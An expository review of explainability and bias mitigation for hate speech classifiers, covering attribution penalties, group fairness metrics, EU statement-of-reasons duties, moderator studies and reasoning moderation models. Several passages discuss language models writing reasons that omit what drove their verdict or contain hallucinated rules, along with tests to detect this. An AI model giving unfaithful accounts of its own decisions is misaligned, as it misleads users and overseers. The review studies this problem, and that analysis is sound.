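Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, give the example of a New York Times sentence about violence among black Africans, which a BERT classifier labelled as hate speech. They had trained the classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, 8 percent of them hateful. To find out which words it relied on, they used sampling and occlusion. This method replaces a word's neighbours with alternatives from a language model, masks the word in each version, and averages the change in the output:

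φ(w) = average over sampled neighbours of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s is the score for "hateful" minus the score for "not hateful", before softmax. "Jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among the 20 words with the highest average importance.

Kennedy and colleagues then drew up a list of 25 group names from the most heavily weighted words in a simpler classifier, and added a penalty to the training loss:

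total loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers every listed name in the post. This is the usual joint objective with a target of zero for some words and no target for the rest.

Sampling the neighbours matters because a group name should affect the classifier's output when it appears next to an insult. Suppose masking "Muslims" in "Muslims are vermin" lowers s by 2. Plain occlusion, which keeps the neighbouring words fixed, would give the name an importance of 2 and a penalty of 4α. Sampling and occlusion also masks the name in versions such as "Muslims are voting" and averages the results. If the name makes no difference in most of them, its average importance is close to zero, and the classifier can still treat the name and the insult together as worse than the insult alone.

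For testing, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the 25 names and presumably no hate speech outside quotations. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiment with the published code. The table gives both sets of results, in percent, for the models trained on Gab.

| Training | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news | F1 on Gab, repeat | Accuracy on news, repeat |
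|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

A classifier that labeled everything harmless would score 100 percent on the news articles, so the two columns have to be read together. In the original results, the stronger penalty removed more than half of the false positives and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the names worked as well on the news articles but lowered F1 by more than four points, mainly because the model missed more hate speech.

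The replication supports the direction of the effect on Gab, but the 4-point gain from sampling and occlusion is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 5 points. For classifiers trained on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the original study found that news accuracy rose from 92.3 to 95.4 percent with α = 1, whereas Purohit and colleagues found that it fell from 91.9 to 90.9 percent. The ordinary Stormfront classifier already made few mistakes on news, so there was less to correct.

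After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words and "infection" rose 2,556. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the model had learned from the context of the names. But the penalty acted directly on the sampling and occlusion scores used for the ranking, so the fall of the group names shows only that the penalty worked as intended. The rise of other words is more informative, though one of them is "stayed", which rose 5,606 places and gives little reason for any classification. The news test is better evidence because it depends only on the model's predictions.

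### The same idea with integrated gradients

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, had already tried a similar penalty on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their classifier was a small convolutional network, an older design that looks for telling runs of two to four words. It gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085, and integrated gradients attributed most of the higher score to "gay". Their explanation loss is

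explanation loss = Σ (a_i − t_i)²

where a_i is a word's integrated-gradients score. The target t_i is 0 for identity terms. For any other word the target is the word's own score, so that word adds nothing. Liu and Avci searched for the best weight λ on held-out comments and settled on one million. The two probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144.

They also tested the model on template sentences such as "Being gay is wonderful", with different identity terms in the same slot. For each term, they took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, and added up the differences. The sum fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and F1 on ordinary comments rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every identity term with one placeholder reduced the sum to zero, because it made the sentences identical, but F1 fell to 0.607.

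The benefit was much smaller on real comments than on templates. Among Wikipedia comments that contain identity terms, false positives fell from 1.1 to 0.8 percent of all comments, while missed toxic comments rose from 5.7 to 5.8 percent. Because templates target the fault, they exaggerate how often users would notice the repair.

The word vectors provide evidence, separate from the guided attribution, of a change inside the model. In the ordinary network, the ten words with vectors closest to that of "gay" were all insults or obscenities. After training with the penalty, the closest was the blank padding token, followed by mostly unrelated words. The explanation loss did not update the word vectors directly, so they moved only because the rest of the network had changed.

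The penalty applies to the comment as written, without sampled neighbours. Liu and Avci acknowledge that it makes the classifier disregard an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. It also slows training, which took 30 minutes with 50 gradient steps per attribution and six minutes with ten, compared with one minute without the penalty. Applying the penalty to an already trained classifier took only two more passes through the data and removed nearly as much of the bias.

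*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* supports this combined use more broadly. In its experiments, training with explanation losses reduced bias in hate speech classifiers with little drop in performance, and explanations could still be used to detect biased predictions in the models trained this way.

### Doing without a word list

Both penalties are summed over a fixed list of terms, so they do nothing for a group that the developer left out. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on English tweets labelled for misogyny. It scored models by how well they separated hateful from harmless template sentences about women, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Plain BERT scored 71.0, and BERT with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty scored 78.1. Without "woman" and "women" on the list, the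 penalised model scored 68.6, slightly worse than plain BERT.

Their alternative encourages every token to take in more of its context. For token i, they average its attention weights over the heads, apply softmax to the averages to get a_ij, and compute the entropy:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

Entropy is highest when attention is spread evenly. The training loss subtracts the average entropy of the tokens in each layer:

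total loss = classification loss − α Σ over layers of (average H_i)

In a four-token text, spreading attention evenly gives an entropy of 1.39. The extra softmax flattens the weights, so a token that attends only to itself still has an entropy of 1.27. The setting of α therefore matters a great deal.

On the English tweets, the entropy model scored 80.1 on the templates. Its F1 for misogynous tweets was 70.8, compared with 70.2 for plain BERT and 60.5 for the model with the penalty on group names. In one harmless tweet, the writer calls a "girl" hysterical and describes dancing with happiness. Plain BERT and the entropy model classified it correctly, but the model with the penalty classified it as misogynous.

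The averages make the results on the other two datasets look more convincing than they are. On Italian tweets, the template score rose from 47.3 to 48.6, so both models did worse than guessing. On a dataset where 88 percent of the posts are hateful, the score rose from 69.4 to 74.3, but the entropy model's F1 for hateful templates was 67.5, close to the 66.7 a model would get by flagging every sentence. The entropy model ranked the sentences better than plain BERT, but at its normal cut-off it would still have flagged most of the harmless ones.

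Attention entropy can also suggest words to check. Attanasio and colleagues ran an ordinary fine-tuned BERT over its training tweets and listed the words with the lowest average entropy. The list included "girls" and several obscenities, as expected, but also "trying", which a list of identity terms would not include. Low entropy shows that the model uses little context when processing a word, but it does not show that the label depends on that word. They recommend the list only as a starting point for debugging.

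### Measuring errors by group

Single scores can hide the kind of error that a group suffers. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore proposed three versions of AUC, the chance that a random toxic post scores higher than a random harmless one:

- Subgroup AUC takes both posts from those that mention the group.
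- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless posts that mention the group with toxic posts that don't. A low value warns of false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic posts that mention the group with harmless posts that don't. A low value warns of missed hate speech.

Take eight invented posts with these toxicity scores:

| | Harmless posts | Toxic posts |
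|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Do not mention Muslims | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.70 |

Within the posts about Muslims, every toxic post outranks every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1.00. The BNSP AUC is also 1.00. The BPSN AUC compares the harmless posts about Muslims, which score 0.30 and 0.60, with the toxic posts from the rest of the data, which score 0.50 and 0.70. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.75. The classifier ranks posts about Muslims correctly among themselves but scores them all too high. Any threshold low enough to remove the toxic post at 0.50 also removes the harmless one at 0.60.

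If that harmless post had scored 0.40, all three measures would be 1.00 even though posts about Muslims would still score higher than comparable posts. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues add a measure that compares toxic posts with other toxic posts and harmless posts with other harmless posts.

Mathew and colleagues used the three AUCs on HateXplain and combined the ten groups' scores with a power mean:

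combined score = (1/10 Σ m_g⁻⁵)^(−1/5)

where m_g is the AUC for group g. With nine groups at 0.90 and one at 0.50, this gives 0.73, while the ordinary average would be 0.86. A model therefore can't make up for failing one group by doing well on the others.

Training BERT on rationales raised all three combined scores. The recurrent network's BPSN fell from 0.662 to 0.636 with rationales, although Mathew and colleagues write that rationales reduced bias on every measure. This drop means the network became more likely to confuse harmless posts about a group with toxic posts about something else. Even the best model had a subgroup AUC of only about 0.7 for posts about Asians, and harmless posts about Hispanic people seemed especially likely to be misclassified as toxic.

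Mathew and colleagues credit the improvement to the group names inside the rationales. This is surprising given the work on penalties. Annotators often mark a group's name as part of the reason for a hateful label, so an explanation loss on attention increases the weight on the same words whose importance Kennedy and colleagues push to zero. Rationales could still help if the model learned to connect the name with the insult beside it, but these scores don't show whether it did. In the model of Eilertsen and colleagues, guidance had almost no effect on the same measures.

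All three AUCs also depend on the labels being right. Researchers who reviewed the apparent errors of Eilertsen and colleagues' model found derogatory language about groups in some posts labelled normal. A classifier that correctly gives such a post a high score gets a lower BPSN AUC.

### Results for each group

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* compares, for each identity group, an ordinary RoBERTa with one trained to match its attention to rationales. Across the 795 HateXplain test posts that refer to an identity, rationale training lowered the false positive rate from 33.4 to 26.9 percent and barely changed the share of toxic posts missed. The preprint's percentages for each group, combined with the group sizes, imply the following numbers of posts.

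| Group | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged, before → after | Toxic posts | Missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 33 → 34 | 284 | 19 → 15 |
| LGBT | 50 | 22 → 22 | 135 | 17 → 23 |
| Muslim | 34 | 15 → 11 | 149 | 12 → 8 |
| Jewish | 20 | 15 → 15 | 142 | 5 → 5 |
| Other | 70 | 33 → 38 | 116 | 18 → 15 |

The preprint emphasizes the improvement on posts about Muslims, which amounts to four fewer false positives and four fewer misses. The guided model did worse on harmless posts about the "Other" groups and missed six more toxic posts about LGBT people. Large disparities remained, with the guided model flagging three quarters of the harmless posts about Jewish people and about a third of those about Muslims, although 20 posts are too few for a precise rate.

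The group results also don't match the overall result. Across the five groups, total false positives rose from 118 to 120, while the overall rates imply a fall from about 123 to 99. Posts can belong to several groups, but this can't fully explain the mismatch, because the overall figure covers about 367 harmless posts and the groups contain at most 228. The preprint must have defined identity references differently in the two tables.

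The two models have identical results, to three decimals, on the 1,129 posts without an identity reference. This also suggests a problem with the data, because two separately trained models would hardly ever make the same number of each kind of mistake on so many posts. The preprint presents its group analysis as a diagnosis, not as proof of fairness, and these numbers support no stronger claim.

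### Fair predictions and fair explanations

A classifier can make equally few mistakes about two groups and still explain its decisions about one of them badly. A moderator would then get helpful highlights on posts about women, say, and confusing ones on posts about refugees. Talukdar and colleagues measure this with an explanation fairness gap:

gap = highest μ_g − lowest μ_g

where μ_g is the average AUPRC between the attribution and the human rationale over posts about group g. They compute it for eight groups in HateXplain.

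Two additions to RoBERTa are meant to reduce the gap. A rationale head predicts which tokens annotators marked, and a small adversary network is trained to predict the targeted group from the classification token's vector. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, which trains it to make the group harder to predict. With weights of 0.2 for the rationale loss and 0.5 for the adversary, the reported gap was 0.03 under integrated gradients and 0.02 under SHAP, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.08 and 0.07 for BERT.

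The next table shows what each part contributed.

| Training | Macro F1 | AUPRC, integrated gradients | Gap, integrated gradients | AUPRC, SHAP | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| With rationale head | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| With adversary | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

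Most of the reduction in the gap comes from the adversary. The rationale head mainly brings the explanations closer to the human marks. Neither integrated gradients nor SHAP is used in training, so this would mean the model itself had changed. But the effect is in doubt, because each model was trained with a single random seed and, in a separate test of different adversary weights, the model with only the rationale head had an AUPRC of 0.55 and a gap of 0.061 under integrated gradients, no better than the model trained on labels alone.

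Some of the other figures are also questionable. BERT's AUPRC under integrated gradients was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, a gap of 0.11 rather than the reported 0.08. In the main comparison, the full model also trained for up to 20 epochs, while the ordinary models trained for 10.

The SHAP gaps rest on only 1,000 posts. If these have the same mix of groups as the whole dataset, the smallest group has about 70. The reported effect sizes imply that AUPRC varies between posts with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the average for that group has a standard error of

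0.3 / √70 = 0.036

This is larger than the full model's gap of 0.02. Noise alone also produces a gap between the highest and lowest of eight group averages. Even for BERT, the SHAP differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

Talukdar and colleagues conclude that fair predictions and fair explanations are related but distinct goals. The distinction is sound, but they report accuracy and F1 for all posts together and no error rates by group, so their results cannot show whether a model with fairer predictions has fairer explanations.

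### A gap in faithfulness

The gap measures plausibility, as Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge. A small gap means that highlights agree with annotators about equally well for every group, which could be true of a classifier that relies on "Muslim" in one set of posts and on insults in another. AUPRC also depends on the share of words that annotators mark. If they marked 40 percent of the words in posts about women and 25 percent in posts about refugees, random scores would produce a gap of roughly 0.15. Subtracting the AUPRC that random scores get for each group would remove most of this effect.

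A bigger limitation is that the measure excludes harmless posts that name a group, where a classifier's reliance on identity terms is most damaging. Measuring agreement requires a human rationale, and HateXplain has none for normal posts.

A faithfulness version could include them, because deletion tests don't need words marked by humans. The formula would use each group's average comprehensiveness or sufficiency in place of AUPRC and otherwise stay the same. The highlights would have to be equally long for every group, and the scores would have to be adjusted for the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives posts about one group an average probability of 0.90, and deleting the highlighted words lowers it by 0.55. For another group, the average is 0.70 and the drop is 0.37. The raw gap between the drops is 0.18. If a blank input gets 0.30, the highlights account for 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 of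 the possible drop in the first group and 0.37/0.40 = 0.93 in the second, so the gap nearly disappears.

Researchers would also need to control for differences between posts about different groups, such as their length, their vocabulary and how openly they insult the group. Pairs of sentences that differ only in the group's name would do this, but the text would be less natural. Reporting the gap in explanation quality between groups separately for false positives would show whether explanations fail on the posts that users are most likely to appeal.

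*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini and Erdogan, 2025) compared common post-hoc methods across three tasks and five language models, and found that explanations differed significantly by gender in faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A moderation team could therefore use the same explanation tool on every post and still give some groups less reliable reasons.

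## Written reasons for moderators and users

When a platform removes a post, the user must decide whether to appeal, and a moderator hearing the appeal must decide whether the post broke a rule. They could not learn which rule the platform applied, or why the post breaks it, from word-importance scores alone, even if every score were perfect. European law requires platforms to provide both the rule and the reason, and language models can now write them in sentences.

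### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when a hosting service removes, blocks or demotes a user's content, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the service must then send the user a statement of reasons with at least this information:

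- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term of service that the content breaks, and why it breaks it
- how the user can contest the decision

The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and give the user a reasonable chance to contest the decision. Users of online platforms then have at least six months to complain, and under Article 20 a platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

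A word highlight could meet part of this duty. In "they are vermin and should leave", a highlight on "vermin" would show the user which part of the post is in dispute. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about Instagram that a statement must identify the disputed part, and that a general reference to the terms of service is inadequate. This is a campaign group's reading, not a ruling. But a highlight alone seems unlikely to be enough, because it doesn't name a rule or explain why the word breaks it. Adding a sentence saying that the platform's hate speech rule prohibits comparing people to animals would come much closer to meeting the duty.

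Article 17 requires the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", though it does not address how a model works. If a classifier removes the post automatically because of "they" and the notice cites "vermin", the notice arguably misstates what the platform relied on. The user might replace "vermin", post again and have the new post removed too. If a moderator read the post and made the decision, the moderator's own reasons matter more than the explanation of the classifier's output.

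A separate right in the EU's AI Act relates more closely to the model. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises it, people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that Article 17 comes with no benchmark for how specific a reason must be, so platforms in effect decide. Platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which sorts them into 17 categories. Earlier studies cited by Ranucci and colleagues found that over 99.8 percent of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law, that the free-text explanations are often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms examined add nothing meaningful to the mandatory category.

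The database is weaker evidence of what individual users receive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does not contain the moderated content, and platforms must remove personal data before submitting a statement. A notice that quoted the disputed words could therefore look much vaguer in the database.

Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years. A vague reason makes it harder for a user to tell whether a decision is worth contesting.

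### Professional moderators and tagged posts

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations save moderators time. Twenty-five experienced moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. In one block they saw only the post. In another they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke (a "generic explanation"). In the third they saw a structured explanation, with phrases in the post marked and labelled. For example, in "immigrants are parasites", it would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

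The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, while generic ones made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32). Over 800 posts, or about four hours of work, structured explanations would save about 18 minutes. Neither kind changed accuracy significantly.

The effect on speed varied widely between moderators. With structured explanations, 36 percent became significantly faster, 52 percent did not change and 12 percent became slower. All those who slowed down had started with the structured explanations, and Calabrese and colleagues suggest that they were still getting used to posts unlike the ones they normally review. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the structured explanations. Sixty percent reported using them consistently, compared with 8 percent for the generic ones.

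A generic explanation gives a moderator about as much information as a category in the EU database. The structured version also shows where the problem is and why each phrase matters. The study did not include highlights without labels, so it can't show whether marking the words alone would have been enough.

The explanations came from human annotations, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53 percent. In each block, 80 percent of the posts were hateful, and any explanations shown with them were correct. Another 10 percent were harmless posts that the simulated system had wrongly flagged, and the last 10 percent were hateful posts with a wrong explanation. A moderator who trusted the system would still have made the right decision on the last group, so the harmless posts are the better test of whether an explanation can mislead. Explanations did not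 make moderators less accurate on those posts either. But a real model that explained half its decisions badly might save no time, since moderators complained about errors even at this lower rate.

### Who bears the cost of an explanation

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked whether explanations affect some reviewers worse than others. Their 283 participants were online crowdworkers standing in for moderators, and roughly half were Asian. Each judged 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech, only six of which were hateful.

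A third of the participants saw no explanation and a third saw LIME highlights. The rest saw a counterfactual explanation, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer labeled as hateful. The researchers wrote the edits themselves because language models of the time had produced poor ones. Before and after the task, participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, on a five-point scale.

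| Measure | Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in negative feelings | No explanation / highlights | 3.42 / 1.70 | 0.033 |
| Rise in negative feelings, counterfactuals | Asian / non-Asian | 4.11 / 1.74 | 0.045 |
| Seconds for 12 tweets, counterfactuals | Asian / non-Asian | 257 / 349 | 0.012 |
| Increase in agreement with biased statements | No explanation / counterfactuals | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.023 |

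With counterfactual explanations, Asian participants worked faster than the others but felt worse afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this would give a platform trying to save money a reason to assign hateful posts to the people those posts target. Highlights did better overall, though there was weak evidence that they increased agreement with biased statements more among non-Asian participants (p = 0.083).

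These are small to moderate effects from one short task. Five measures, three conditions and two groups allow many comparisons, and some would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The direction of the results is still a good reason to measure more than speed and accuracy when testing explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights reduced distress because participants could look at the few most hateful words without reading the whole tweet. If so, moderators who skip the rest of a post could miss words such as "he is wrong" that make it harmless.

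A search for studies with moderators found none that compared post-hoc explanations with explanations from a model trained to give them. Nguyen and colleagues used LIME on an ordinary classifier, and Calabrese and colleagues did not use explanations generated by a model. It is therefore unknown whether rationale training produces highlights that help moderators, even where it brings the highlights closer to the words annotators marked.

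### A reason before or after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it. The order of the verdict and the reason therefore matters. For a post P, a label C and a written reason R, the two orders are

label first: p(C, R | P) = p(C | P) × p(R | P, C)
reason first: p(R, C | P) = p(R | P) × p(C | P, R)

If the model writes the label before the reason, the text of the reason can't have influenced the label. Asking a trained model "why did you remove this?" produces a post-hoc explanation of this kind. If the model writes the reason first, the label can depend on the reason, but it doesn't have to, because the model can still read the post.

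A developer can train a model to write a label and then a reason for it, as in *HARE*. This training is explanation-aware, even though every reason comes after the label.

### HARE

In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two sets of posts, SBIC and Implicit Hate, in which people had written short notes about the group a post targets and what it implies. These notes skip steps. For example, the note for a joke about "dark" humour that "picks cotton" is "black folks are slaves", with no explanation of the link to American history. Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model to explain step by step whether and why each post was offensive. One version of the method gave the model only the post, and a second added the human notes.

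They then trained much smaller models to write the label followed by the explanation. When GPT-3.5 gave the wrong label, they dropped its explanation and trained on the correct label alone. The table gives the percent accuracy of one of the small models, Flan-T5 large. The last two columns are for models trained on SBIC and tested on new datasets.

| Training | SBIC | Implicit Hate | HateXplain | DynaHate |
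|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.7 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Labels and human notes | 83.5 | 80.1 | 68.8 | 64.7 |
| Labels and GPT-3.5 explanations | 85.2 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| The same, with GPT-3.5 shown the human notes | 84.9 | 81.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

The gains are largest on the new datasets, at 6 to 7 points for HateXplain. The model writes the label before the explanation, so the gains can't come from reasoning about each new post in writing. Learning to write explanations must have changed how the model processes posts. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to the better reasoning in the explanations, but each SBIC post also appeared with up to four different explanations, and that variety could have made memorising harder. A control that pairs posts with explanations of other posts would help separate these possibilities. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran a similar control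 with random words.

Reasoning step by step before answering did not reliably improve GPT-3.5's own accuracy, which fell from 80.1 to 73.5 percent on SBIC and rose by less than half a point on Implicit Hate.

The filter on the training explanations checks only the label, so a poor explanation can pass. One SBIC joke says that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. Annotators read it as implying that black people should be slaves. GPT-3.5 correctly labeled the joke offensive, but its explanation first cited a stereotype about white people and then mentioned making light of slavery. In another case, a trained model's explanation called the phrase "burlap sack" a "clear reference" to an unnamed American sex trafficking scandal. Yang and colleagues take this to show that the model understands historical context, but nothing in the post points to such a scandal.

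*HARE* used GPT-4 to grade the explanations for 50 hateful posts that every model had classified correctly. Its explanations scored higher than those of a model trained on the human notes. The scores are evidence of plausibility, as judged by GPT-4 rather than a human reader, but they do not show what the models' labels depended on.

### GuardReasoner

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained models that write the reason before the verdict. The models moderate conversations with chatbots instead of social media posts, deciding whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. The training data contain about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps after seeing the correct labels, so the models learn to reason before a verdict by training on text that was written to justify a known answer.

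In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and then the label:

loss = −ln p(R, C | P) = −ln p(R | P) − ln p(C | P, R)

The finished 8-billion-parameter model writes about 260 tokens per query, versus 17 for a version trained on labels alone, so most of the terms in the loss concern the wording of the reasoning. As with a loss on attention, the model can achieve a low loss on the reasoning without basing its labels on the right evidence.

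The second stage concentrates on hard cases. The model answers the same training example several times, and Liu and colleagues keep examples with both right and wrong answers. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a laptop. In one answer the model reasons that this is ordinary computing and labels the request harmless, and in another it reacts to "kill" and labels it harmful. Training then makes the first answer more likely relative to the second:

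loss = −α ln σ(A − B)

A measures how much more likely the correct answer, including its reasoning, has become since the start of this stage. B measures the same for the incorrect answer, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher when more of the answers were wrong. An answer counts as correct if its label is correct, so the model is also trained to imitate bad arguments that end in the right label.

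The table gives F1 scores in percent for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful replies | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one dataset | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| Labels, all datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning, first stage | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning, both stages | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first stage. The size of the gain is uncertain because neither baseline is an entirely fair comparison. The better baseline was trained on fewer examples than the reasoning model. The other used the same sources as the reasoning model but scored only 56.6 on refusals, which suggests a problem with mixing the datasets. The 5-point gain over the better baseline is the safer figure, though some of it may come from the extra data. The reasoning raised the time per query from 14 to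 36 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the explanations help people find mislabelled examples. Three annotators reviewed the model's apparent errors while seeing its predictions and explanations, and the corrected labels raised its F1 on harmful requests from 81.1 to 89.9. Reviewing only the apparent errors was bound to raise the score, as it was in Eilertsen and colleagues' study. The annotators here had also read explanations supporting the model's answers, so the increase could partly reflect how persuasive those explanations were.

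*GuardReasoner* is one of several models that reason before giving a verdict. *RSafe* (2025) trains another such model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying text to copy.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take two inputs: a platform's rules, written in ordinary language, and the content to be classified. The model reasons about both in writing and gives a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes the models as versions of the company's open reasoning models further trained on this task.

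In an internal test, each text came with several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the label was right under all of them. The larger model got 46.3 percent right, compared with 32.5 percent for the model it started from. On two public datasets with simpler tasks, F1 rose by about 2.5 points. Because the original model also reasons before answering, these figures show the benefit of training on policies but provide little evidence of how much reasoning helps.

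OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the text of the reasoning, whereas *GuardReasoner* was trained to copy another model's text. This removes one obvious incentive for the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply, so a platform that pasted it into a statement of reasons could cite a rule that doesn't exist.

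OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. The written policy is an advantage mainly when rules change or labelled examples are scarce.

### Testing whether a written reason is faithful

A written reason has no scores that an evaluator could use to choose words for deletion. The counterfactual test gets around this by changing the post first and checking the reason afterwards. It works on any model that writes reasons, whether before or after the verdict:

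1. Run the model on a post and record the verdict. Suppose it labels "my neighbours brought us dinner" harmless.
2. Insert a word that might matter, as in "my Muslim neighbours brought us dinner", and run the model again.
3. Set the pair aside if the verdict stays the same. If the verdict changes to hateful, the inserted word made the difference, because nothing else changed.
4. Read the new reason. If it claims that the post mocks people for sharing food and never mentions that they are Muslim, it has left out the word that changed the verdict.

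Repeating this over many posts gives a failure rate:

failure rate = changed verdicts whose reason omits the word / all changed verdicts

If inserting a word into each of 1,000 posts changes the verdict on 40, and 28 of those posts' new reasons omit the inserted word, the failure rate is 70 percent. A reason such as "the post is hateful because it is about Muslims" would pass, because the test measures faithfulness, not plausibility.

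A model that repeats the whole post in every reason would always pass the test, just as highlighting every word gives perfect recall. A stricter version therefore also checks that the reasons mention influential words more often than words with little effect, measuring influence by changes in probability as well as changes of verdict. Language models can also give different answers to the same post, so the evaluator has to run each version of the post several times to be sure that the inserted word caused the change. The test finds omissions, but it would miss an invented detail like the trafficking scandal.

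If a model reasons before giving its verdict, an evaluator can also delete the reasoning, or replace it with an argument for the opposite conclusion, and check whether the verdict changes. If the probability of "hateful" is 0.95 with the model's own reasoning and 0.93 without it, the reasoning had almost no effect on the verdict. As with other deletion tests, the missing text can itself cause a problem, because a model that has always reasoned before answering may behave oddly without its reasoning.

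Passing this second test is not enough, because the written reason can still omit its own cause. The word "Muslim" could lead the model to write that the post mocks people, and that sentence could then lead it to label the post hateful. The highlight in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example omits its cause in the same way.

Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and OpenAI report neither test for their moderation models. They measured accuracy, had GPT-4 grade the explanations, or had people review labels while seeing the explanations. These evaluations would not detect a well-written reason that leaves out the word "Muslim", so there is no good basis yet for telling users that these reasons explain why their posts were removed.

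### Fast models that give no reason

Reasoning about every post is expensive, so platforms tend to reserve it for hard cases. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model assesses. *SafeChat*, a talk by Pereira (2026), describes a similar arrangement at the delivery company DoorDash, where fast models handle the obvious messages and a language model scores the rest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes one model with two modes, one that only classifies and a slower one that writes out its reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies.

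Some newer models still apply a written policy but don't produce reasoning. According to *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), the company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B in October. It applies a policy written in plain English in under 50 milliseconds, gives a yes-or-no judgement, and needs no retraining when the policy changes. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a smaller model from the same company that returns one probability for each policy category and generates no text.

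Other companies have made the same choice. *CoPE* (2025) presents a 9-billion-parameter policy model that answers in under 200 milliseconds, and Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* describes a related model that outputs a single 0 or 1. FriendliAI hosts a 3-billion-parameter moderation model that outputs a yes or no with a confidence score.

These models process policies as a language model does, but they give a moderator no more explanation than an ordinary classifier does. A platform that removes a post in the EU based on their output must still give the user a reason. The probabilities for each category can identify the rule, but not the part of the post that broke it. The platform could use a larger language model to write the rest, but that model did not make the decision, so its explanation could only be a guess about what the first model relied on.

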